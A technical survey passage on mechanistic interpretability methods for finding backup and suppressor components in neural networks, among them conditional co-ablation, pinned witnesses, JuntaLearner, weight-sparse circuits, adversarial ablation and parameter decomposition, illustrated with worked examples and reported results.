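Completeness tests can reveal that something is missing, but they don't identify it. Freezing can. The researcher records every activation in the intact network, removes the primary unit, and runs the network again while holding a later unit at its recorded value. Gong and colleagues measure how much that later unit had been compensating as

repair = F(primary removed) − F(primary removed, later unit frozen)

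In the two-unit example, the output stays at 1 when P is removed but drops to 0 if the backup is also frozen at 0, so the backup's repair is 1. In the three-unit example, forcing A from 3 to 0 leaves the target at 0 if C is free to change and at −4 if C is frozen at 2, so C's repair is 4. Freezing reveals both the backup and the suppressor, but both have positive repair scores, so a researcher has to tell them apart by what each contributed in the intact network.

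Freezing units one at a time can miss backups that have backups of their own. Suppose a second backup, B₂ = max(0, 1 − P − B), also feeds the output. When P is removed and B is frozen at 0, B₂ rises to 1 and the output doesn't change. Freezing B₂ alone doesn't change the output either, because B already compensates for the loss of P. Both units score 0, and only freezing them together reveals a repair of 1. Freezing every later part gives the direct effect of P accurately but doesn't identify the parts that would have responded.

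### Conditional co-ablation

Freezing measures a unit's response to the loss of the primary unit. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, measures how much more the network depends on a unit after that loss. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then takes three steps for each remaining unit:

1. Remove the unit from the intact network and measure the change in the output.
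2. Remove the primary set, then remove the unit as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

For a language model, Gong and colleagues measure the size of a change by the variance of the changes in the token scores, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Turner and colleagues measured the effectiveness of a weight in much the same way.

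In the small examples, the square of the change in the output can replace this variance. Removing the backup alone does not change the output, but removing it after P lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the backup scores 1² − 0² = 1. An irrelevant unit scores 0. If A is the primary set in the three-unit example, removing C raises the target by 4 while A is present and has no effect once A is gone, so C scores 0² − 4² = −16. A search for high scores therefore finds backups and ranks suppressors of the primary set last.

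The subtraction isolates the interactions between a unit and the primary set. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed that the usual score for a single part mixes the part's own effect with effects that depend on the state of other parts. As a result, a part that matters only under certain conditions can look irrelevant or more important than it is. Removing either P or the backup alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 1, so the whole effect is an interaction. With three primary heads, a candidate can take part in seven interactions: three with one primary head, three with two, and one with all three. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a unit's ablation effect equals the sum of these interactions, so researchers don't have to measure each one. The method can't separate the seven, and interactions with opposite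 signs may cancel.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by ranking the 141 heads that are not name movers. It ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best gradient-based score computed on the intact model. Using only the effect after removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Many heads matter both before and after the name movers are removed, and the subtraction takes them out of the ranking.

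Gong and colleagues tested whether any serious damage to the model would make the backups stand out. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. When they used these sets in place of the name movers as the primary set, the probability fell to about 0.40, a little worse than chance. The result evidently depends on which heads are missing rather than on how badly the model is disturbed, so the method depends on the analyst supplying the right primary set.

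The list of known backups comes from a similar experiment, so the figure of 0.941 is less impressive than it looks. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and chose the eight heads that then had the largest direct influence on the margin. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy them, and the other two favour the repeated name. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution, which is close to Wang and colleagues' method, gives 0.971. Co-ablation's top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and its top 20 included six.

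Gong and colleagues therefore also tested whether the top eight heads act as backups. They measured how much the margin drops when the name movers are removed, both in the full model and in a circuit, and defined the circuit's incompleteness as the difference between the two drops. This is a matched-knockout test with one choice of K.

| Eight heads chosen by | Incompleteness after adding them to the circuit | Margin lost when they are frozen | Change on unrelated text when they are removed |
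|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' list | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Effect after removal, without the subtraction | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Adding the heads found by co-ablation roughly halved the circuit's incompleteness, which had been 0.47. Leaving out the subtraction reduced it even further, but freezing the eight heads chosen that way barely reduced the margin, and removing them disturbed unrelated text far more. Those heads mostly matter for everything, so choosing by incompleteness alone would have favored the wrong set.

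Outside this one circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed twelve groups of heads covering four roles, such as induction and detecting repeated tokens, then froze each remaining head to measure its repair. Co-ablation scores agreed with repair more often than not in eleven of the twelve cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. A high score is therefore a weak predictor of how much a particular head will compensate.

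They also tested eight other models, from six families, on repeated random tokens. They removed the strongest induction heads and used co-ablation to choose which other heads to add to the circuit. This worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but it beat the much simpler rule of adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. Both ways of choosing heads helped, which is some evidence against Rushing and Nanda's impression that other heads don't make up for lost induction heads.

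The method takes little compute. Ranking 141 heads takes 283 runs over the prompts, and for a model with 8 billion parameters it took six minutes on one graphics processor. However, these tests considered only attention heads. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, much of the compensation came from late MLP layers that suppressed the answer less, and a search restricted to heads can't find those layers.

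### Pinning witnesses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their method from the philosophical treatment of Suzy and Billy, in which we hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hits the bottle. They call the parts that stay fixed witnesses. In a language model, they take a prompt and an alternative prompt with a different answer. If M is a set of heads and W a set of later heads, the effect of M is

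unpinned effect = F(original) − F(M takes its values from the alternative prompt)

pinned effect = F(original) − F(M takes its values from the alternative prompt, W keeps its original values)

Pinning is therefore the same operation as freezing, used for a different purpose. Gong and colleagues freeze a later part to measure that part, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues pin later parts to measure an earlier one fairly. In GPT-2 small, pinning raised the name movers' effect from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered the backups' effect from 0.74 to 0.60.

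Researchers rarely know in advance which parts to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly chosen witnesses. They also alter heads in sets rather than one at a time, because a set that contains both a primary head and its backup reveals their joint effect. The two precautions overlap, but they don't give the same answer. Add an irrelevant unit N to the two-unit example and alter two units at a time:

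| Units set to 0 | Output lost, nothing pinned | Output lost, later units pinned |
|---|---|---|
| P and the backup | 1 | 1 |
| P and N | 0 | 1 |
| The backup and N | 0 | 0 |

A unit's score is the average loss for the pairs that contain it minus the loss for the pair that doesn't. With nothing pinned, P and the backup both score 0.5 and N scores −1. With pinning, P scores 1, while the backup and N both score −0.5. Pinning correctly identifies P as the source of the answer, but it makes the backup indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit.

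### JuntaLearner

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of heads, so scoring them all is out of the question for a real model. JuntaLearner, the search method in the same paper, learns which sets are worth testing. It works as follows:

1. Give every head a number that controls how likely the search is to select it. All the numbers start out equal.
2. Draw several sets of heads, replace their outputs with those from the alternative prompt, and measure the loss in performance. Pin some later heads if desired.
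3. Use gradients to adjust the numbers so that sets with larger effects become more likely.
4. Move to smaller sets and repeat. For GPT-2 small, the set size falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.

The heads' final ranking depends on how strongly and consistently the adjustments favoured them. Large early sets make it likely that a primary head and its backup are altered together, and the smaller sets help separate useful heads from those that were only in the same sets. Unlike co-ablation, this method requires no primary set, but the analyst must still supply a pool of candidates, which in the main experiments contained only attention heads.

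Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying a repeated sequence, and keeping track of which object is in which box. They averaged each score over circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small circuits, and capped it at 1. The table gives the means over all 15 combinations of model and task.

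| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one group of settings per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Altering one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, a gradient estimate | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The most important comparison is with altering one head at a time, because that method ignores interactions. With one group of settings per model, JuntaLearner leads it by 0.01 or less. The larger lead in the first row comes from choosing the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task, an advantage the other methods did not have. Accounting for interactions therefore improved the average circuit only slightly on these tasks, even though it completely changes the order of the name movers and their backups.

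The benefits of JuntaLearner are clearer in the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. With fixed settings, it beat every gradient-based method on all three scores when the researchers pooled the five tasks. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for altering each of the 1,024 heads in turn. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than that exhaustive test. On Qwen3-1.7B, one of the gradient methods found circuits with some of the best kill scores on four of the five tasks but negative net scores on three, because it kept selecting the same heads for different tasks.

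Starting with large sets improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads. Pinning, which holds every eligible witness at its original value, lowered all the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it lowered kill and faithfulness but raised net. The example with N suggests a reason for the lower kill scores. Pinning pushes backups down the ranking, and a circuit that omits them will do badly on the kill test because all the remaining heads can respond. If Qwen3's backups also serve other tasks, leaving them alone would do less collateral damage and raise the net score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention that Qwen3 may have many such backups, but they did not look for them.

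A second comparison used a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, and the candidates for the faithfulness test also included MLP layers. Matryoshka attribution, which tests how well a network runs on its highest-ranked parts alone, reached high faithfulness with smaller circuits, but these often performed better than the full model. When the score penalised circuits for performing either better or worse than the full model, JuntaLearner's circuits scored a total of 9.1 out of 12 and Matryoshka attribution's scored 1.0. Leaving out suppressors would make a circuit outperform the full model, as happens when a circuit contains A but not C, but the comparison doesn't establish that this was the cause.

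### How the replacement value changes the result

All these methods have to replace the output of the part they remove with something. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, so they used the part's average output instead. They computed this average over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to detect.

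Ahmad and colleagues treat each replacement of a neuron's activation as a dose on a scale λ, which is 1 at the neuron's original value and −1 at its value on the opposite statement. If those values are 3 and 1, replacing the activation with 2 gives λ = 0, but replacing it with 0 gives λ = −2, well outside the range between the two statements' values. A later unit that contributes 1 − 2λ would then go from −1 to 5, so zero ablation would make it look like a very powerful backup. For the neurons they studied, the dose from zero or mean ablation varied between pairs of statements and sometimes fell outside the normal range.

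In tests of necessity, knocking out a circuit can even do more damage than knocking out the entire model. Shi and colleagues found this for indirect objects, and for a task about completing years, when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence in which they had changed the important words. It did not happen with zero ablation. By the definition above, such a circuit has a kill score of more than 1, which is why Vaidyanathan and colleagues limit its contribution to the net score.

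Conditional co-ablation is less sensitive to this choice because it uses the same replacement before and after removing the primary set. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking of GPT-2 small's heads with four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Removing heads one at a time | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Average activation | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation from another prompt or position | 0.691 | 0.961 |
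| Random values with the same mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Holding the normalisation scale fixed raised the result for zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation had made many unrelated heads look slightly more important after the name movers were removed, so the ranking was less clear.

### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and did not find one. They studied how models distinguish people from things when completing a sentence. "The bridge was inspected by the" should end with a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should end with something like a storm. They measured the distinction by taking the average score of over 400 nouns for people and subtracting the average score of a similar number of nouns for things.

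For each of four models, the researchers used a gradient method to rank the connections between attention heads, MLP layers, the input and the output. They defined the circuit as the smallest group of top-ranked connections with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then deleted the circuit from the list of connections and repeated the search on what was left. In a second version, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

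| Model | Connections in the circuit | Best faithfulness after deleting the circuit | Best faithfulness after deleting the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.0004 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.0002 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

A compact backup circuit would have restored much more of the behaviour. Ablating the top 20 connections left a faithfulness of between 0.014 and 0.056, while ablating any other set of 20 that the researchers tried left at least 0.58. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the main circuit is necessary in these experiments. They acknowledge that the search could have missed redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that appears only with other sentences or another measure of success.

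The design could also have hidden a compact backup. One of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which prepares information about the verb for later layers. A backup that relies on the same information would fail along with the main circuit. The full circuits are also large, so some of the deleted connections may have belonged to a backup. A more direct test would keep the connection to the first MLP layer, remove the later MLP layers that contribute most to the preference for people or things, and measure which other parts then become more important.

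## Small circuits that score well but misdescribe the network

The circuits Punzo and colleagues found have too many connections for anyone to check one by one. Researchers can get much smaller circuits by training networks that have few weights. Such a network has fewer connections to leave unexplained and fewer places for a suppressor or a backup. But a small circuit can produce the right answers by a method the network doesn't use, and high faithfulness scores don't rule this out.

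### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from or write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many of them.

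The researchers describe these models in very small units called nodes. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

The search, called pruning, gives every node an adjustable number that determines whether it stays in the circuit. A gradient method adjusts these numbers to reduce the task error plus a penalty for every node that stays. Pruning freezes each excluded node at its average activation over the training text. The target was an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Pruning does not change the model's weights, but the researchers rescale and shift the pruned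 circuit's output scores afterwards. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in equally good code-predicting dense models, which are ordinary models with nearly all weights nonzero. Removing a circuit's nodes from the complete model made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

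Even in a sparse network, a small circuit that reproduces the output may not be the only pathway that supports it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits reproduced at least 95% of the model's probability for the right word. Removing the circuit cut that probability at least fivefold in only 11 cases. For some prompts, much of the probability remained, which suggests that other pathways supported the same word.

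### Two circuits that people can read

The clearest example from Gao and colleagues is a circuit that closes a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
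2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive signal favours a double mark and a negative one favours a single mark.

The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in the complete model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher could feasibly look at all 41. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on the whole training distribution and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning.

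A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This explanation predicts that the network will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 that a single bracket gives among 20 tokens.

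The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence than a high score on the original task, because the researchers used the circuit to predict how the model would fail on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

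But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that the fastest hardware multiplies solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros barely speed it up. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it worse at predicting code. Widening it while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect this approach to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

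Deleting weights from a dense model after training (pruning) would avoid some of this drawback, but it may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation.

### Testing single weights on the whole training distribution

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether a short rule could describe everywhere that a weight matters. They tested four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse one and a dense one trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m.

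For each weight in a random sample from the MLP layers, they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They gave these passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short pieces of code. One rule, for example, was that the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applies and measured

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

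They also restored the weight only where the rule does not apply, and called the result of the same formula the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, so

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above the original, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.0008 above the original, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, which passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applied to every token would have perfect recovery without describing anything, so the researchers also rejected rules that apply to more than half of all tokens.

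| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on the text used to write the rule | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most informative. Nearly all the apparent successes in the dense models disappear there, because the rules fitted accidental features of the text. Sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the strictest test. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. About a quarter of the weights that affect the loss most when removed pass the strictest test.

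The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Using a different one changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. Better rules might raise the rates further, since nearly all existing rules use only two or three neighbouring tokens. A rule such as "inside a string that is still open" would need to use more of the text.

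Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a rule specifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. Their method also removes one weight at a time, so a weight would appear to have little effect if others could compensate for its removal.

### A circuit for a nonsense task

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) repeated the circuit experiments of Gao and colleagues with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main comparison mostly held up. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller.

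Drori then checked whether the circuits describe what the models do. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach, he" with the right pronoun. Drori changed the required answers to nonsense, so that the next word had to be "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, though the sensible version of the task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Training had not taught the model to continue sentences in this way, so pruning had created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to remove.

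The circuit for the sensible task was misleading too. In the complete model, an attention head at the end of the sentence attends mostly to the name. Pruning removed all the nodes that determine where this head attends, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. It still copies the right information, because the only nodes left to copy respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. A researcher who studied this circuit would miss how the head finds the name, which is an important step in the complete model.

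Some nodes also have different roles before and after pruning. In a circuit for a second task, one node lowers the score of "him" if the first person named is female, because its activation at the end of the sentence depends on whether that person is male or female. In the complete model, the same node's activation at that position does not depend on the first name. Another node distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning. In both cases, pruning does not change the weight from the node to the output, but the label that explains this weight in the circuit is wrong for the complete model.

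### Circuits that fail when two people have the same gender

Drori's second task is a simplified version of indirect object identification. The model has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the largest model but one, using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of these prompts:

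- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. If both are male, the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". On same-gender prompts, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, counting only "him" and "her", compared with 0.89 when the genders differed. The model cannot have been relying on the second rule, which would have given the right pronoun a probability near 0.

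Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to 0 on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the second rule. Others did not, although the model and the training prompts were the same. A researcher who pruned the model once could have reached either explanation, and could not have told from the score on the original prompts which one was wrong.

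### How normalisation enlarges a small contribution

Pruning can improve a circuit's score in an unintended way through layer normalisation. Drori found that the residual stream was smaller in magnitude in the pruned model, so the final normalisation step amplified the remaining nodes' contributions, as it does when a single head is ablated.

Suppose 40 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 4, and the complete stream has a size of 10. After normalisation, the signal is 4/10 = 0.4. A circuit that keeps 5 of these nodes adds 0.5. But if removing everything else shrinks the stream to a size of 1, the circuit's signal is 0.5/1 = 0.5, which is stronger than the complete model's even though the circuit's nodes add only an eighth as much. If we still divide by 10, the circuit's signal is 0.05.

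When Drori held the divisors at their values in the complete model, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. This supports the explanation, but fixing the divisors did not make the circuits reliable. They did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two sparse models and worse in the smaller one. Drori could not explain the difference and suspects that the settings chosen for each model may have contributed.

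Drori's conclusion is limited to the pruning method, and the experiments do not show that sparse training is a mistake or that every circuit from a sparse model is wrong. Drori also replaced excluded nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than the averages Gao and colleagues used. Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful but larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Gao and colleagues also have other evidence for the circuits they studied by hand, including their successful predictions of mistakes in the complete model.

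They also acknowledge that their circuits do not pass causal scrubbing, the strictest available test. It requires, among other things, that any node outside the circuit can take any value it has during training without affecting performance on the task. Early experiments showed that this was much harder to satisfy than requiring the circuit to work with each excluded node held at its average.

### Choosing parts that no longer cancel

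A researcher who commented on Drori's post suggested how pruning can produce behaviour that a network lacks. Many nodes have large effects that cancel out in the complete network, so a search that removes some of these nodes and keeps others can get almost any result.

Suppose five nodes contribute +1, +3, −3, +4 and −4 to an output, so the network's output is 1. If we ablate the +3, −3 and −4 nodes, the remaining two give 1 + 4 = 5. If the task's target output is 5, this two-node circuit gets a perfect score, although the network never produces 5. The circuit's nodes and weights are accurate, but it misdescribes the network because it omits the −4 node, which always cancels the +4 node in the full network.

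A larger network offers many more combinations of nodes. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and pruning uses gradients to find a combination that performs well. This would explain how Drori found a circuit for a nonsense task. It could also explain why pruned circuits often outperform the model they came from, since pruning tends to remove suppressors.

The commenter's remedy is to stop ablating all the excluded nodes at once. There are two versions:

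- In stochastic ablation, we multiply each excluded node by its own random number between 0 and 1, so some nodes almost disappear and others stay nearly intact.
- In adversarial ablation, an optimisation procedure called the adversary chooses those numbers to make the circuit's result as bad as possible.

In the example, an adversary that restores −4 brings the output back from 5 to 1, which shows that the two-node circuit misdescribes the network. If it also restores −3, the output falls to −2.

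| Nodes kept | Output with all others ablated | Average output under stochastic ablation | Lowest output under adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and +4 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −6 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, keeping only the first node gives the right output when all the others are ablated, and the right average under stochastic ablation. But single random trials are off by about 2 on average, and an adversary can cause a much larger error by restoring only the −3 and −4 nodes. Only the circuit with all five nodes passes the stricter test.

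An explanation of how the intact network reaches an output of 1 can leave out the cancelling pairs, but predicting the effect of an edit requires them, because deleting +3 alone would change the output from 1 to −2.

### Restrictions on the adversary

An adversary with complete freedom would reject good explanations too. Suppose that 100 circuits have nothing to do with the current input, but each adds a little interference to the output, +0.1 from half of them and −0.1 from the other half. The total is 0, so it seems reasonable to call these circuits unimportant. But an adversary could remove only the 50 negative contributions and raise the output by 5.

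*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by requiring the adversary to make the same choices for a whole batch of texts. If the signs of the 100 contributions vary independently from text to text, the 50 that the adversary keeps to do damage on one text will mostly cancel on any other, typically leaving a total of about +0.7 or −0.7. The adversary can then do serious damage only by finding combinations that matter on many texts, such as +4 and −4 in the five-node example.

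This restriction also fits how people would use an explanation. Someone who wants to delete a model's knowledge of biology would make one edit and apply it to every input. Disturbing one unrelated text would be a minor problem, but disturbing thousands would not. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how strong the adversary should be.

### Splitting the weights into components

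Bushnaq and colleagues use adversarial ablation to find the units of an explanation as well as to test it. Their approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights themselves into components instead of replacing a layer, as a transcoder does. For a weight matrix W, the decomposition is

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one component. The direction v determines what the component responds to, and u determines what it writes. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. An extra term holds whatever the components leave out, so the sum equals W exactly.

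A second network estimates how important each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is this estimate, the method multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays intact. If g = 0, the multiplier is r, which can take any value in the range. Training draws r at random in some runs and lets the adversary choose it in others. It adjusts the components and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original model's while as few components as possible count as important.

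The varied ablations rule out a trivial solution in which the method creates a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the model's output on that text alone. Switching on only the right component would then give perfect results without revealing anything about the model. Stochastic or adversarial ablation would also partly switch on components for other texts, which would spoil the output.

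Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were ever important. On average, 205 components were important for a given token. Stochastic ablation raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training, so the ablations still remove a good deal of what it learned.

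The components are only partly resistant to an adversary, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant components can still destroy the model's predictions. After 20 steps of optimisation, the adversary could make the predictions diverge from the original model's by 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps by 25.3 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats.

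### Six components or 150

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" best shows how the tests differ. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the components responsible for this prediction, once with a simple search that completely ablated all other components and once with stochastic and adversarial ablation.

| Probability of "her" | 6 components, from the simple search | 150 components, from the stricter search |
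|---|---|---|
| All other components ablated | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Stochastic ablation | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial ablation | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six components carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and the other two detect the verb "lost" and promote words such as "her". The six also give the right answer when "lady" replaces "princess". They clearly help the model produce "her", but they do not suppress the pathways that would lead to different words. The 150 components suppress those pathways much better, though the adversary can still lower the probability below the original 0.586.

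Stochastic ablation did not expose the smaller circuit and even raised its score. Random sampling rarely produces the most damaging combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversary to an earlier method that used only random ablations.

A second example compares both tests with an actual deletion. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted a few attention components in layer 1, the full model's probability fell to 0.015. They then removed the same components from the circuit they had found for this task. When they ablated all components outside the circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000. With adversarial ablation, it fell to about 0.02. Here, only the adversarial test correctly predicted the effect of the deletion on the full model.

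The researchers also edited the model by changing the output of one component, which responds to the beginnings of emoticons such as ":)". The edit made the model much more likely to continue them with "o", for a surprised face. This confirmed their interpretation of the component, though they chose the example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

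### Larger models and remaining interference

Parameter decomposition has not yet produced a similar account of a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed single matrices in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tie each component to a feature in the model's activations and train the components to reproduce the matrix's output, while Bushnaq and colleagues use the output of the whole model.

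To test whether components had a clear meaning, they showed a language model four passages that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time for their components and 20% of the time, the same as random guessing, for components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

However, Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that components survive independent ablations, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their components are therefore easier to label but have not passed the test that the six-component circuit failed.

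Decomposing weights into components does not remove interference. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish components that respond to the current activations from those that affect the output. Because of superposition, many more components respond than affect the output, and later components may suppress the effect of a strong response. Multiplying the directions of two components would therefore suggest connections that the model does not use, as happens with virtual weights between features.

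Cao and colleagues allow for this with a score similar to expected residual attribution. It multiplies the match between two components' directions by the earlier component's average contribution, counted only where the later component is active. The score therefore also depends on the choice of texts.

If we treat the nodes of a weight-sparse network as its features, most connections between features are exactly zero. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this is the method's main advantage because it guarantees that there are no interference weights. The guarantee depends on each node having only one meaning, but Gao and colleagues found that in their more complex circuits, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions. A weight between two such nodes can still be useful for one pair of concepts and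 interfere with another.

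## Limits on what the unanalysed weights can do

A search for hidden suppressors and backups can miss some of them. Even adversarial ablation only tests the combinations that an optimiser reaches. Researchers can sometimes avoid the search by proving that everything they left out is too weak to change a conclusion.

### Forty weights and four hundred

Suppose a researcher has analysed the main inputs to a unit and found that together they push it 3.0 above its threshold. Forty other weights remain unexplained. None is larger than 0.05 in size, and each multiplies an activation between 0 and 1. The most they can subtract is

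40 × 0.05 × 1 = 2.0

so the unit stays at least 1.0 above its threshold. This holds for every input on which the analysed part supplies 3.0, whatever the forty weights mean. It even holds if someone ablates an earlier part and a backup becomes active, provided that the forty activations stay between 0 and 1 and the analysed part still supplies 3.0.

With 400 such weights, the worst case is 20, from which we can't conclude anything. But if their signs were random and all 400 sources were fully active, their sum would typically be about √400 × 0.05 = 1. The researcher's conclusion is probably right on most inputs, but this calculation can't establish it. The same problem applies to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which have many small unexplained weights.

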